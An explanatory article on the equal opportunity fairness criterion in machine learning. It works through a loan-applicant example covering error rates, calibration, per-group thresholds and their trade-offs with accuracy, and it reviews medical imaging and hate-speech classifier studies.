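# Equal opportunity and equal false negative rates in machine learning, and their conflicts with calibration and accuracy

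## Error rates, base rates and scores

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into two classes using the available evidence about each. Banks use classifiers to predict which loan applicants will repay, and hospitals use them to identify malignant tumours. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed equal opportunity, a fairness criterion that requires people who merit acceptance to have the same risk of wrongful rejection whichever group they belong to. This criterion can conflict with high accuracy, with scores that mean the same thing in every group and, when the classifier keeps learning, with low regret, which means little excess loss compared with the best single predictor chosen in hindsight. One example introduces nearly all the terms needed to state these conflicts exactly.

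### Two groups of loan applicants

A bank receives 1,000 loan applications from group A and 1,000 from group B. In group A, 600 applicants would repay a loan and 400 would default. The bank's classifier accepts 480 of the 600 and 80 of the 400. In group B, 300 would repay and 700 would default, and the classifier accepts 180 of the 300 and 70 of the 700. (A real bank would not have all these numbers, because it never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid.)

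An applicant counts as truly positive if he or she would repay, and acceptance counts as the positive label. Each applicant then falls into one of the four cells of a confusion table.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (would repay, accepted) | 480 | 180 |
| False negatives (would repay, rejected) | 120 | 120 |
| False positives (would default, accepted) | 80 | 70 |
| True negatives (would default, rejected) | 320 | 630 |
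| All applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |

"Positive" here means the outcome that merits the benefit. The textbook chapter *Classification* warns that in work on loan default, "positive" often means the undesirable outcome, default itself, which swaps the meanings of false positive and false negative. In that usage, the 240 creditworthy people the bank rejected would be false positives. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, give the example of parole, where the "positive" class can be the people who commit a new crime. Comparing error rates across studies therefore requires first checking which outcome each study calls positive.

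The bank wrongly rejects 120 people in each group, which is one in five of those who would repay in group A and two in five in group B. The counts give five rates for each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 600 / 1,000 = 60% | 300 / 1,000 = 30% |
| False negative rate | 120 / 600 = 20% | 120 / 300 = 40% |
| False positive rate | 80 / 400 = 20% | 70 / 700 = 10% |
| Positive predictive value | 480 / 560 = 85.7% | 180 / 250 = 72% |
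| Accuracy | 800 / 1,000 = 80% | 810 / 1,000 = 81% |

The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of a group that is truly positive. It would stay the same if the bank changed its classifier, but it depends on the definition of "positive" chosen. In the credit data that Hardt and colleagues analysed, anyone who fell 90 days or more behind on any of their accounts over the next 18 to 24 months counted as a defaulter. A credit score of 620 corresponded to an 18% rate of default by that measure, but to only about a 2% chance of default on an individual new loan.

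The false negative rate is the share of truly positive people whom the classifier labels negative. One minus this rate is the true positive rate, which medical researchers call sensitivity and computer scientists often call recall. The false positive rate is the share of truly negative people whom the classifier labels positive. To calculate either rate, we first group people by whether they are truly positive or truly negative, then count how many in the group the classifier mislabeled.

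Positive predictive value is the share of people labelled positive who are truly positive. For a bank, this is the share of approved loans that are repaid. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, describe sensitivity as working backward in time from an outcome that was unknown when the prediction was made, and positive predictive value as working forward from the prediction. An applicant who would repay has reason to care about the false negative rate, while a lender reviewing approved loans will care more about the positive predictive value.

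Accuracy is the share of all labels that are correct, and by that measure the classifier does slightly better in group B. Yet creditworthy people in group B face twice the risk of rejection. The arithmetic behind this is simple. If p is the base rate,

accuracy = 1 − [p × false negative rate + (1 − p) × false positive rate].

For group A the bracket is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.20. For group B it is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.19. People who would repay make up only 30% of group B, so their high error rate has a fairly small effect on the group's accuracy, and the low error rate among the other 70% more than offsets it.

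If the bank rejected every applicant in group B, it would be right 70% of the time but have a false negative rate of 100%. A rule that gives everyone the same label is a constant classifier. In *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints*, Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021) call the accuracy of the best constant classifier trivial accuracy, and use it as a baseline that any properly trained classifier ought to beat. For the two groups together, trivial accuracy is 55%, because 1,100 of the 2,000 applicants would default.

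### Scores and thresholds

Many classifiers compute a score for each person, which is higher the more likely the person is to be positive, and then compare it with a cutoff called the threshold. Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt call such a rule a threshold classifier in *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*. The score can come from a complicated model or from simple arithmetic. For example, body mass index is a person's weight divided by the square of their height, and a doctor who considers everyone with an index above 30 to be at risk of diabetes is using a threshold classifier.

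Fannie Mae, which buys home loans from American lenders, long required a credit score of at least 620 in its automated underwriting system. It dropped that minimum in November 2025, according to Orrick's *Fannie Mae updates Selling Guide, removes minimum credit score* (2025). The company now applies a minimum threshold to its own assessment of credit risk instead, according to its *Desktop Underwriter Credit Risk Assessment Updates*.

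Suppose the bank in the example also uses a score, which estimates the probability that the applicant will repay. The score takes only five values, to keep the table short.

| Score | Group A: applicants | Group A: would repay | Group B: applicants | Group B: would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 480 | 432 | 100 | 90 |
| 0.6 | 80 | 48 | 150 | 90 |
| 0.4 | 200 | 80 | 100 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 160 | 32 | 150 | 30 |
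| 0.1 | 80 | 8 | 500 | 50 |

The choice of threshold determines the classifier. With a threshold of 0.5, the bank accepts everyone in the top two rows. As before, that is 560 people in group A, of whom 480 would repay, and 250 in group B, of whom 180 would.

| The bank accepts | Group A: false negative rate | Group A: false positive rate | Group B: false negative rate | Group B: false positive rate |
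|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 only | 28% | 12% | 70% | 1.4% |
| 0.6 and above | 20% | 20% | 40% | 10% |
| 0.4 and above | 6.7% | 50% | 26.7% | 18.6% |
| 0.2 and above | 1.3% | 82% | 16.7% | 35.7% |

Lowering the threshold can only add to the people accepted. Some of those added would repay, so the false negative rate falls, and some would default, so the false positive rate rises. No threshold can eliminate both kinds of error if the score ranks some defaulters above some repayers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar example in which one group has a base rate of 30%. Lowering that group's threshold from 0.50 to 0.30 cuts its false negative rate from 52.6% to 26.6% and raises its false positive rate from 9.3% to 26.9%.

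An ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis, with one point for each threshold. If a bank accepts nobody, its point is at the bottom left corner, and if it accepts everybody, its point is at the top right. Accepting people by lottery gives the diagonal between these corners, and the more predictive a score is, the further its curve rises above that diagonal. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen repayer has a higher score than a randomly chosen defaulter, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an area of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. In the example, the area is 0.85 for group A and 0.82 for group B.

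Each group has its own curve, and a common threshold can correspond to quite different points on them. At 0.5, group A is at (20%, 80%) and group B at (10%, 60%). The gap at this threshold comes from where the cutoff falls among each group's scores, not from the score being less useful for identifying repayers in group B. If the bank accepted 400 of the 480 group A applicants who score 0.9, chosen at random, and nobody else from that group, it would accept 360 of the 600 repayers and 40 of the 400 defaulters. Group A would then have the same error rates as group B, with a false negative rate of 40% and a false positive rate of 10%.

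ROC curves from real data often differ between groups. Hardt and colleagues drew them for four racial groups from a sample of about 300,000 American credit scores from 2003, and found that the scores separated defaulters from non-defaulters better among white people than in the other groups. They stress that a lower curve means the scores predict default less accurately for that group, not that its members default more often.

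### Calibration and the best threshold

The bank's score has another property, visible in any row of the score table. Of the 80 people in group A with a score of 0.6, 48 would repay, which is 60%. Of the 150 in group B with that score, 90 would repay, again 60%. This is calibration within groups: among the people in a group who receive score s, a fraction s are truly positive. In symbols,

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s for every score s and every group g,

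where Y = 1 means that the person would repay, S is the score and G is the group.

Calibration over the whole population is a weaker condition than calibration within each group. Suppose 100 people from each group have a score of 0.6, and 70 would repay in the first group and 50 in the second. Overall, 120 of 200 would repay, which matches the score, but the score is too low for the first group and too high for the second. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a decision-maker who knew this would have an incentive to treat people with the same score differently according to their group.

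A well-calibrated score can still be uninformative. The bank could give every applicant in group A a score of 0.6 and every applicant in group B a score of 0.3. These scores would be perfectly calibrated within each group, but the bank couldn't use them to distinguish applicants who will repay from others in the same group. Positive predictive values can also differ between groups when the bank applies a threshold to calibrated scores. In group A, 480 of the 560 accepted applicants have a score of 0.9, whereas most accepted applicants in group B have a score of 0.6. The positive predictive values are therefore 85.7% in group A and 72% in group B, even though applicants with the same score repay at the same rate in both groups.

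Ordinary machine learning often produces scores that are nearly calibrated within groups, even when calibration isn't a training goal. *Classification* describes a standard model that predicts income from census data for California, Texas and Florida, and its scores were nearly calibrated for each of the three largest racial groups. This tends to happen when the model's inputs include group membership or features that predict it. Calibration can still fail when a model is used on new people. Van Calster and colleagues took a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant and tested it on 894 women whose data had not been used to develop it. Malignant tumours were 23% more common than the model's probabilities implied.

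When scores are calibrated, the costs of the two errors determine the best threshold. Take an applicant with a probability s of repaying. Accepting this person risks a false positive, at an expected cost of (1 − s) × C, where C is the cost of a false positive. Rejecting risks a false negative, at an expected cost of s × D, where D is the cost of a false negative. Accepting is cheaper whenever

s > C / (C + D).

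The group does not appear in the formula. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) proves more generally that if scores are calibrated within groups, the same threshold minimises the expected loss for every group.

This threshold can be very high or very low, depending on which error is worse and by how much. Hardt and colleagues consider a lender for whom a false positive costs 82/18 (about 4.6) times as much as a false negative, which puts the threshold at 0.82. For ovarian tumours, missing a cancer is the worse mistake, and doctors often use a threshold of 0.1, which treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary advanced operation. At that threshold, the model studied by Van Calster and colleagues missed 20 of 434 malignant tumours (a false negative rate of 4.6%) and flagged 164 of 460 benign ones (a false positive rate of 35.7%).

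If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2. Applying it to the true probability of a positive outcome given the available features produces the Bayes classifier, the most accurate classifier those features allow. If the bank's scores are those true probabilities, its threshold of 0.5 already produces the Bayes classifier, and no other rule based on the same features could be right more than 80% of the time in group A or 81% in group B.

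## What equal false negative rates require

The bank in the example rejects 20% of the people in group A who would repay and 40% of those in group B. Equal opportunity requires these two figures to be the same. Hardt and colleagues define it for a classifier whose label Ŷ is 1 if it accepts a person and 0 if it rejects them. The classifier satisfies equal opportunity if

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B).

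In lending, equal opportunity requires that people who would repay have the same chance of getting a loan in either group. That chance is the group's true positive rate. The false negative rate is one minus the true positive rate, so equalizing one across groups equalizes the other. Ramnarayan (2018), in *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning*, states the criterion directly in terms of false negative rates.

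Equal opportunity does not restrict how the bank treats people who would default. If the bank accepted 240 of the 300 repayers in group B, its false negative rate for that group would fall to 20% and match group A's. The bank would then satisfy equal opportunity whether it accepted none of the group's 700 defaulters or all of them.

Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues define alongside it, closes this gap. It requires

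P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B) for both y = 1 and y = 0.

The equalized odds condition is equal opportunity when y = 1 and equality of false positive rates when y = 0. Any classifier that satisfies equalized odds therefore satisfies equal opportunity, but the reverse isn't true.

A perfect classifier satisfies both criteria, since it makes no errors in any group. A bank that rejects everyone also satisfies them, with a false negative rate of 100% in both groups. Meeting the criterion therefore doesn't show that a classifier is good, and Hardt and colleagues look for the classifier with the lowest expected loss among those that meet it.

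An auditor can check either criterion using only each person's group, label and true outcome. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria oblivious, and point out that often no other kind of test is possible because the score's formula is secret. They also show that an oblivious test cannot always reveal whether a score uses group membership. In one imagined case, the most accurate score combines a legitimate predictor of repayment with the applicant's group, or with a stand-in for it such as the language spoken at home. In another, the most accurate score is wealth, which determines the chance of repayment and differs between groups. They choose the numbers so that group, outcome and score have the same joint distribution in both cases. A test of error rates must therefore give the same result for both.

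### How it differs from other criteria

The last four rows show different ways the bank could change whom it accepts in group B while leaving its decisions in group A alone.

| | Repayers accepted | Defaulters accepted | False negative rate | False positive rate | Share accepted | Positive predictive value | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 480 of 600 | 80 of 400 | 20% | 20% | 56% | 85.7% | 20% |
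| Group B, equal opportunity | 240 of 300 | 70 of 700 | 20% | 10% | 31% | 77.4% | 13% |
| Group B, demographic parity | 168 of 300 | 392 of 700 | 44% | 56% | 56% | 30% | 52.4% |
| Group B, predictive parity | 150 of 300 | 25 of 700 | 50% | 3.6% | 17.5% | 85.7% | 17.5% |
| Group B, equal error rates | 150 of 300 | 50 of 700 | 50% | 7.1% | 20% | 75% | 20% |

The equal opportunity row violates equalized odds, because defaulters in group A are twice as likely to get a loan as defaulters in group B. It also violates the other three criteria. In practice, a change can bring a model closer to meeting one half of equalized odds and further from meeting the other. *Explainable AI for chest radiographs* describes an attempt to reduce differences between the sexes in a pneumonia detector. The changes narrowed the gap in false positive rates but widened the gap in sensitivity.

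Demographic parity requires the bank to accept the same share of each group, whatever the true outcomes. In the table, the bank does this by choosing 560 people from group B by lottery. Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity permits this combination of careful selection in one group and careless selection in the other, which can easily happen if the bank has little data on one of them. Demographic parity also rules out the perfect classifier whenever base rates differ. A bank that accepted every repayer and nobody else would accept 60% of group A and 30% of group B.

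Predictive parity requires accepted people to be equally likely to repay in each group. The bank can achieve it by being very cautious in group B and accepting only 175 people there. Six in seven of them repay, the same proportion as in group A, but the bank turns away half of the people in group B who would repay.

One identity connects these criteria. The share of a group that both gets a loan and repays it is

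true positive rate × base rate = positive predictive value × share accepted.

Garg and colleagues use it to show what happens if a classifier satisfies both demographic parity and predictive parity. The right-hand side is then the same for both groups, so the left-hand sides must also be equal: 0.6 × (A's true positive rate) = 0.3 × (B's true positive rate). Repayers in group B would have to be twice as likely to get a loan as repayers in group A. Since no rate can exceed 100%, the bank would have to reject at least half of the repayers in group A.

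Equal overall error rates are the easiest to mistake for fairness, because they sound like equal quality of service. The bank's original classifier had nearly equal error rates despite its unequal false negative rates. *On preserving non-discrimination when combining expert advice* (Blum, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2018) gives a starker example. Two ethnic groups apply to a college, each with 100 applicants of whom 50 are qualified. A racist admissions officer admits everyone in one group and nobody in the other, wrongly admitting 50 applicants from the first and wrongly rejecting 50 from the second. The error rate is 50% in both groups, but the false negative rates are 0% and 100%.

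Blum and colleagues nonetheless propose equal error rates as a criterion for tasks where all mistakes are about equally harmful, which include speech recognition but not college admission.

### Which outcome counts as positive

Hardt and colleagues assume that the positive outcome is the "advantaged" one, such as repaying a loan. If another outcome is coded as positive, a false negative can mean something quite different.

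| Task | Usual positive outcome | False negative | False positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | Person would repay | Creditworthy person gets no loan | Bank lends to someone who defaults |
| Disease screening | Patient has the disease | Test misses the disease | Healthy patient goes for unnecessary tests |
| Predicting re-offending | Person will re-offend | Re-offender gets a low risk rating | Person who would not re-offend gets a high risk rating |

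In lending and in screening, a false negative denies someone a benefit that their true situation merits. Screening fits the definition if we count care as the benefit, because having a disease merits treatment even though it isn't an advantage.

When a model predicts re-offending, the usual coding treats re-offending as the positive outcome, so a false negative is a lenient mistake. Equal false negative rates would only give future re-offenders in each group the same chance of being rated low-risk. People who would not re-offend have reason to care about the false positive rate, which is also central to the dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts. If the benefit is release and people who would not re-offend merit it, equal opportunity means equal false positive rates.

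The algebra is a relabelling. Let Y′ = 1 − Y and Ŷ′ = 1 − Ŷ, so that positive and negative change places. Then

P(Ŷ′ = 0 | Y′ = 1, G) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G).

Swapping the positive and negative classes turns the old false positive rate into the new false negative rate. Equalized odds stays the same because it covers both rates. Predictive parity changes to compare how often the classifier's original negative predictions are correct, instead of its original positive ones.

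Medical researchers sometimes need both codings in one study. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested a chest X-ray model that can predict particular diseases or "no finding", meaning no sign of disease. A missed case of pneumonia is a false negative for the pneumonia label, while a sick patient labelled healthy is a false positive for "no finding". They compared false negative rates for the diseases and false positive rates for "no finding", and describe equality of either as an instance of equal opportunity. That's reasonable, as both rates measure how often the model misses illness, but readers can't tell from the term alone which rate a paper has equalised.

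### Measuring a gap

The simplest measure of the gap between two false negative rates is their difference. For the bank, this is 40% − 20%, or 20 percentage points. The ratio of the two rates is 2.

These measures can give very different impressions. *FairLens* (2026) measured rates of adverse outcomes in models that take both images and text. In healthcare tasks, one model's rates for different racial groups were at most 0.8 points apart, yet its rate for Black people was nine times its rate for Asian people. Another model had a gender gap of 11.8 points but a ratio of only 1.3, because its rates were high for both sexes. Ratios have a further drawback for equal opportunity, because they depend on whether we compare false negative rates or true positive rates. The ratio of the bank's false negative rates is 2, but the ratio of its true positive rates is only 80/60, or 1.33. The difference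 is 20 points in both cases.

Exact equality is rare even for a classifier that treats the groups alike, so it's common to allow a tolerance. Blum and colleagues require expected rates to differ by no more than some number α. Choosing α means judging how much inequality is acceptable.

Hardt and colleagues set aside the problem of small samples, and assume that we know all the rates exactly. An auditor seldom does. What matters is the number of truly positive people in the sample, which can be much smaller than the sample itself. If f is a group's observed false negative rate and n is its number of truly positive people, the standard error of the difference is approximately

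√[f_A(1 − f_A)/n_A + f_B(1 − f_B)/n_B].

Suppose an auditor draws 100 applicants at random from each of the bank's groups, and the bank agrees to lend to all of them to see who repays. Sixty people in the group A sample and 30 in the group B sample repay. The classifier would have rejected 12 of the 60 and 12 of the 30, so the observed rates are 20% and 40%. The standard error is

√(0.2 × 0.8/60 + 0.4 × 0.6/30) = 0.103.

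A 95% confidence interval for the difference extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from −0.2 to 40.2 points. After following 200 loans, the auditor still can't rule out that the rates are equal, or that they differ by 40 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 30 repayers in group B. Even if the auditor knew group A's rate exactly, the margin of error would shrink only from about 20 points to 17.5. With ten times as many applicants from each group and the same observed rates, the interval would be 13.6 to 26.4 points. If only 1% of a group were truly positive, an auditor would need about 3,000 people to find 30 positives.

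When there are more than two groups, researchers often report the gap as the highest rate minus the lowest. This can't be negative, so chance alone makes it positive even if all the true rates are the same. Hospitals also often take several images of one patient, and these are not independent evidence. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) therefore resampled whole patients to estimate how large a gap chance would produce. For sensitivity, that gap was typically 1.44 times as large as the estimate from counting every image separately.

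### Missed disease in chest X-rays

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) made what is probably the best-known measurement of unequal false negative rates in medicine, in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*. They trained neural networks on three public collections totalling 707,626 X-rays: MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital, CheXpert from Stanford and ChestX-ray14 from the US National Institutes of Health. They applied one threshold to all patients and measured how often the networks labelled sick patients "no finding". They code this underdiagnosis rate as a false positive rate, but it is a false negative rate if disease is the positive outcome.

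In the Boston data, the only collection with race and insurance data, underdiagnosis was more common among women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and people insured by Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. Hispanic women had a higher rate than white women. In the NIH data, however, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates, though the test set had only 37 "no finding" images from that age group.

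The groups with more missed disease also had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued that random noise would have increased both kinds of error, and that the models were selectively labelling underserved patients as healthy. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, offer another explanation. When all groups share a threshold, differences in age and in how common disease is can produce the same pattern by shifting both error rates. In CheXpert, 7% of white women over 40 and 9% of Asian and Black women over 40 had the label "no finding". Among women under 40, the figures were 15% for white, 14% for Asian and 21% for Black women. A model with a single threshold would probably miss more disease in the younger women even if doctors had labelled every image correctly.

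Their more serious criticism is that the test images came from the same records as the training images, so the labels in both may contain the same mistakes. Suppose 100 men and 100 women have a disease, and doctors diagnosed all the men but only 80 of the women. A model that copies the doctors' mistakes misses 20 sick women, but its false negative rate measured against their records is 0% for both sexes. A model that finds all 200 cases would look worse, because 20 of its correct diagnoses would count as false positives among women. So if doctors underdiagnose a group, the measured gap in false negative rates may be a poor estimate of the true gap.

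The labels were also noisy. Software had extracted them from radiologists' written reports, and when researchers compared some of the CheXpert labels with radiologists' own annotations, agreement on "no finding" was as low as 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had warned that the records were not an unbiased ground truth. Their results show that the models' errors differed between groups, but not how much of the difference came from the models.

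Yang and colleagues reduced the labelling problem by using images that radiologists or other trained physicians had annotated. On 666 images from CheXpert, their model had larger gaps between groups than the average of three radiologists. For 31 of 48 findings in a Spanish collection, the false negative rates of women and men differed by more than 5 points. The largest difference was 24.1 points, for multiple nodules, with a published confidence interval of 22.5 to 26.0. That finding had only 102 images. If they were split evenly between women and men, the formula above gives a margin of at least 11 points whatever the two rates were, so the published interval looks far too narrow.

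In the most careful measurement so far, Lotfinia and colleagues built 117 chest X-ray models, one for each combination of 13 findings and nine publicly available image encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of numbers). They gave each model a single threshold, chosen to detect 80% of the positive images in a validation set. When they pooled all patients, differences in sensitivity between racial groups were statistically significant in 70 of the models. But all 552 Hispanic test patients came from the Boston hospital, and 1,082 of the 1,407 Asian ones came from Stanford, so the pooled comparison is partly between two hospitals.

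None of the 117 models had a significant racial gap in sensitivity, and therefore in false negative rates, at either hospital. But the gap in false positive rates was significant for 107 models in Boston, where the median gap was 11.8 points, compared with 3.8 expected by chance. At Stanford, it was significant for 54 models, with a median of 5.9 points, compared with 2.9 expected by chance. These models clearly violate equalized odds, but the evidence that they violate equal opportunity by race is weak.

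The false negative rates may still differ. X-rays that show a particular finding are usually much rarer than X-rays that don't, which makes a gap in sensitivity harder to detect. The racial group with the fewest false alarms also tended to have the lowest sensitivity, as one would expect if its scores were lower overall. As far as the tests could detect, the models ranked sick patients above healthy ones about as well in every racial group, so hospitals might be able to reduce the differences by changing thresholds, without retraining the models.

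### Missed abuse in language model classifiers

Differences between patients make all these comparisons difficult. Researchers who study text can avoid this problem by changing one word and keeping the rest the same. Wang and Song (2026) did this in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* with 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a test suite for hate speech detectors. They put each of seven groups, such as women, Muslims and immigrants, into every template and asked four language models whether the result was hateful. The groups here are the targets of the speech, so a false negative leaves abuse against them undetected.

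All four models had an overall balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) above 95%. But Hy4 Preview's false negative rate for hateful statements about women was 8.3 percentage points higher than its average for the same statements about the other six groups. The same gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek Flash and 1.6 points for GLM-5.3-Flash. The confidence intervals for Hy4 Preview and DeepSeek Flash excluded zero.

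Wang and Song also asked the models to explain their labels. Hy4 Preview treated a remark about not being able to stand "women like you" as dislike of one individual, but called the same remark about trans people hate speech. It made this kind of switch in 22 of the 30 templates they compared. The sentences are artificial, and all four models came from Chinese developers, so the size of the gap may not carry over to real posts or to other models. But differences in what people write about women can't explain the gap, because the remarks were the same for each group.

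Giving the models HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not remove the gap. Hy4 Preview's excess for women was still 6.7 points, with a confidence interval of 4.1 to 9.6. The definition doesn't mention immigration status, and the same model's excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 points to 6.7 when the prompt included the definition.

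## Setting a separate threshold for each group

Hardt and colleagues showed that a bank can equalise false negative rates across groups by keeping its existing score and giving each group its own cutoff. They call the resulting classifier a derived predictor, meaning that its decisions depend only on the score, the group and sometimes a random draw. This is a form of post-processing, a correction made after training. To choose the cutoffs, the bank needs past data on scores, groups and outcomes, but not the features behind the score, so it can correct a score whose formula is secret.

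### Finding the thresholds

The bank starts by drawing each group's ROC curve. Equal opportunity requires the bank to operate at the same height, or true positive rate, on both curves. The bank picks a height, draws a horizontal line there and finds where the line crosses each curve. Each crossing gives the threshold for that curve's group.

Suppose the bank picks a true positive rate of 73.3%. In group B, it reaches this rate by accepting everyone who scores 0.4 or more: 220 of the 300 repayers and 130 of the 700 defaulters. In group A, it must accept 440 of the 600 repayers. Accepting everyone who scores 0.9 gives it 432 of them. It can get the other eight, on average, by accepting a random sixth of the 80 applicants who score 0.6.

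The bank then has to choose the best height. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the loss is the number of wrong decisions.

| True positive rate in both groups | Wrong decisions, group A | Wrong decisions, group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 280 | 190 | 470 |
| 72% | 216 | 208 | 424 |
| 73.3% | 213 | 210 | 423 |
| 80% | 200 | 270 | 470 |
| 90% | 230 | 460 | 690 |

The total falls, reaches a minimum and then rises. To raise the true positive rate, the bank must accept people with lower and lower scores, so each extra repayer comes with more defaulters than the last. This makes the loss a convex function of the rate, and Hardt and colleagues find its minimum by ternary search. A computer calculates the loss one third and two thirds of the way along the range, discards the outer third next to the worse result, and repeats this on the rest. Here the first two results are 639 wrong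 decisions at 33.3% and 444 at 66.7%, so the best rate must be above 33.3%.

The search ends at a true positive rate of 73.3%, and so a false negative rate of 26.7%, in both groups. The bank makes 423 wrong decisions, compared with 390 when it used a threshold of 0.5 for everyone. It accepts 40 more repayers in group B than before, but 40 fewer in group A. It still rejects 240 repayers in total, and the 33 additional mistakes are all loans to defaulters. Satisfying equal opportunity with the fewest wrong decisions can therefore make some creditworthy people worse off.

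To avoid rejecting more repayers in group A, a bank could leave that group's decisions unchanged and lower only group B's threshold until it accepts 240 of the 300 repayers there, matching group A's false negative rate of 20%. The cost depends on how well the bank can rank the group B applicants it used to reject.

| What the bank knows about applicants in group B | Defaulters accepted | False positive rate | Accuracy | Positive predictive value |
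|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the original decision | 385 of 700 | 55% | 55.5% | 38.4% |
| The five-value score | 210 of 700 | 30% | 73% | 53.3% |
| A finer score | 154 of 700 | 22% | 78.6% | 60.9% |

If the bank has only the original decisions, it can't tell the 750 rejected applicants apart and has to accept half of them by lottery. With the five-value score, it can accept everyone who scores 0.4 or more and hold a lottery only among those who score 0.2. The last row shows what happens if the bank collects more information, such as rent payments, and builds a finer score. This score leads to the same decisions at a threshold of 0.5 but ranks the rejected applicants better. Lowering the threshold then adds 144 people, of whom 60 would repay.

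Even with the finer score, group B's accuracy falls from 81% to 78.6% and its positive predictive value falls from 72% to 60.9%. The 144 extra borrowers have an average repayment probability of 42%, below the bank's break-even point of 50%. The loss of accuracy can be much larger in other populations. Pinzón and colleagues prove that for some populations, no classifier that satisfies equal opportunity can beat trivial accuracy.

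### Why equalized odds usually needs a lottery

If a score varies continuously, a group's ROC curve includes every true positive rate from 0 to 1, so one fixed threshold per group is enough for equal opportunity. The bank described above needed lotteries only because many applicants had identical scores.

Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, so both groups must be at the same point on the graph, not just at the same height. But two ROC curves may meet only at the corners, where the bank accepts nobody or everybody. Hardt and colleagues avoid this problem by giving a group two thresholds. The bank accepts everyone above the higher one, rejects everyone below the lower one and decides the cases in between by a weighted coin toss. With suitable thresholds and weights, it can reach any point between the group's curve and the diagonal.

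A lottery can move a group to a point below its curve but not above it. The bank can therefore use only points that lie on or below both curves, and at each false positive rate the lower curve is the limit. If one group's curve is lower everywhere, the bank has to classify the other group just as badly.

In the example, the best point available to both groups has a true positive rate of 73.3% and a false positive rate of 18.6%. Group B reaches it with a cutoff at 0.4. In group A, the bank could achieve the same true positive rate while accepting only 53 defaulters, but equalized odds requires it to accept 74, without accepting any more creditworthy applicants. One way to match group B's rates is to accept 99% of the group A applicants who score 0.9 and 7.6% of everyone else in the group, whatever their scores.

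| Rule | Group A: false negative rate | Group A: false positive rate | Group B: false negative rate | Group B: false positive rate | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold of 0.5 | 20% | 20% | 40% | 10% | 390 |
| Best rule with equal opportunity | 26.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% | 18.6% | 423 |
| Best rule with equalized odds | 26.7% | 18.6% | 26.7% | 18.6% | 444 |

### American credit scores from 2003

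Hardt and colleagues tried the method on their sample of 301,536 credit scores from 2003, setting thresholds by race. They compared five rules by calculating the profit under each for a lender that breaks even on people with an 82% chance of not defaulting.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Separate thresholds, chosen only for profit | 100% |
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
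| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Using one threshold for everyone cost the lender almost nothing, which suggests that the scores were close to calibrated within groups around the break-even point. But among people who would not default, it left black people much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people. Demographic parity reversed this disadvantage and cost the lender 30.2% of the maximum profit. Equal opportunity removed the disadvantage and cost the lender 7.2% of the maximum profit.

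Equalized odds cost the lender 19.8% of the maximum profit, over twice as much as equal opportunity, because the lender could no longer benefit from the scores' greater accuracy among white people. It also made loans slightly harder to get for non-defaulters in every group. Under equal opportunity, the lender loses money when it predicts poorly for a group, because it makes more bad loans to that group's members. Hardt and colleagues consider it reasonable to shift the burden of uncertainty from applicants to the lender, since the lender can invest in better predictions and applicants can't.

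The researchers counted default on any account, not just on a new loan, so these percentages don't estimate what a real lender would have lost. They chose that measure because its higher default rate made the difference between equal opportunity and equalized odds easier to see.

### Corrections on new data

Organisations have to choose thresholds using one set of people and apply them to another. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested how well this works with ThresholdOptimizer, a version of the method in the open-source toolkit Fairlearn. The eight evaluations, two of which used the same law school records, covered re-offending, income, bar exams, two kinds of lending, healthcare and school grades, and included 21 combinations of task and model.

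Narla measured gaps in demographic parity and equalized odds, but not equal opportunity on its own. When the demographic parity gap started above 20 percentage points, a correction aimed at that gap narrowed it in 9 of 14 cases. When the gap started below 5 points, the correction widened it in 3 of 4 cases.

The equalized odds results are more relevant to equal opportunity because that measure includes true positive rates. In Narla's figures, a correction aimed at equalized odds narrowed the gap in 12 of the 14 cases where the gap started above 20 points. In the other seven cases, where the gap started below 8 points, the correction narrowed it three times and widened it four times. Equalized odds also includes false positive rates, so we can't tell from these results whether false negative rates moved closer together.

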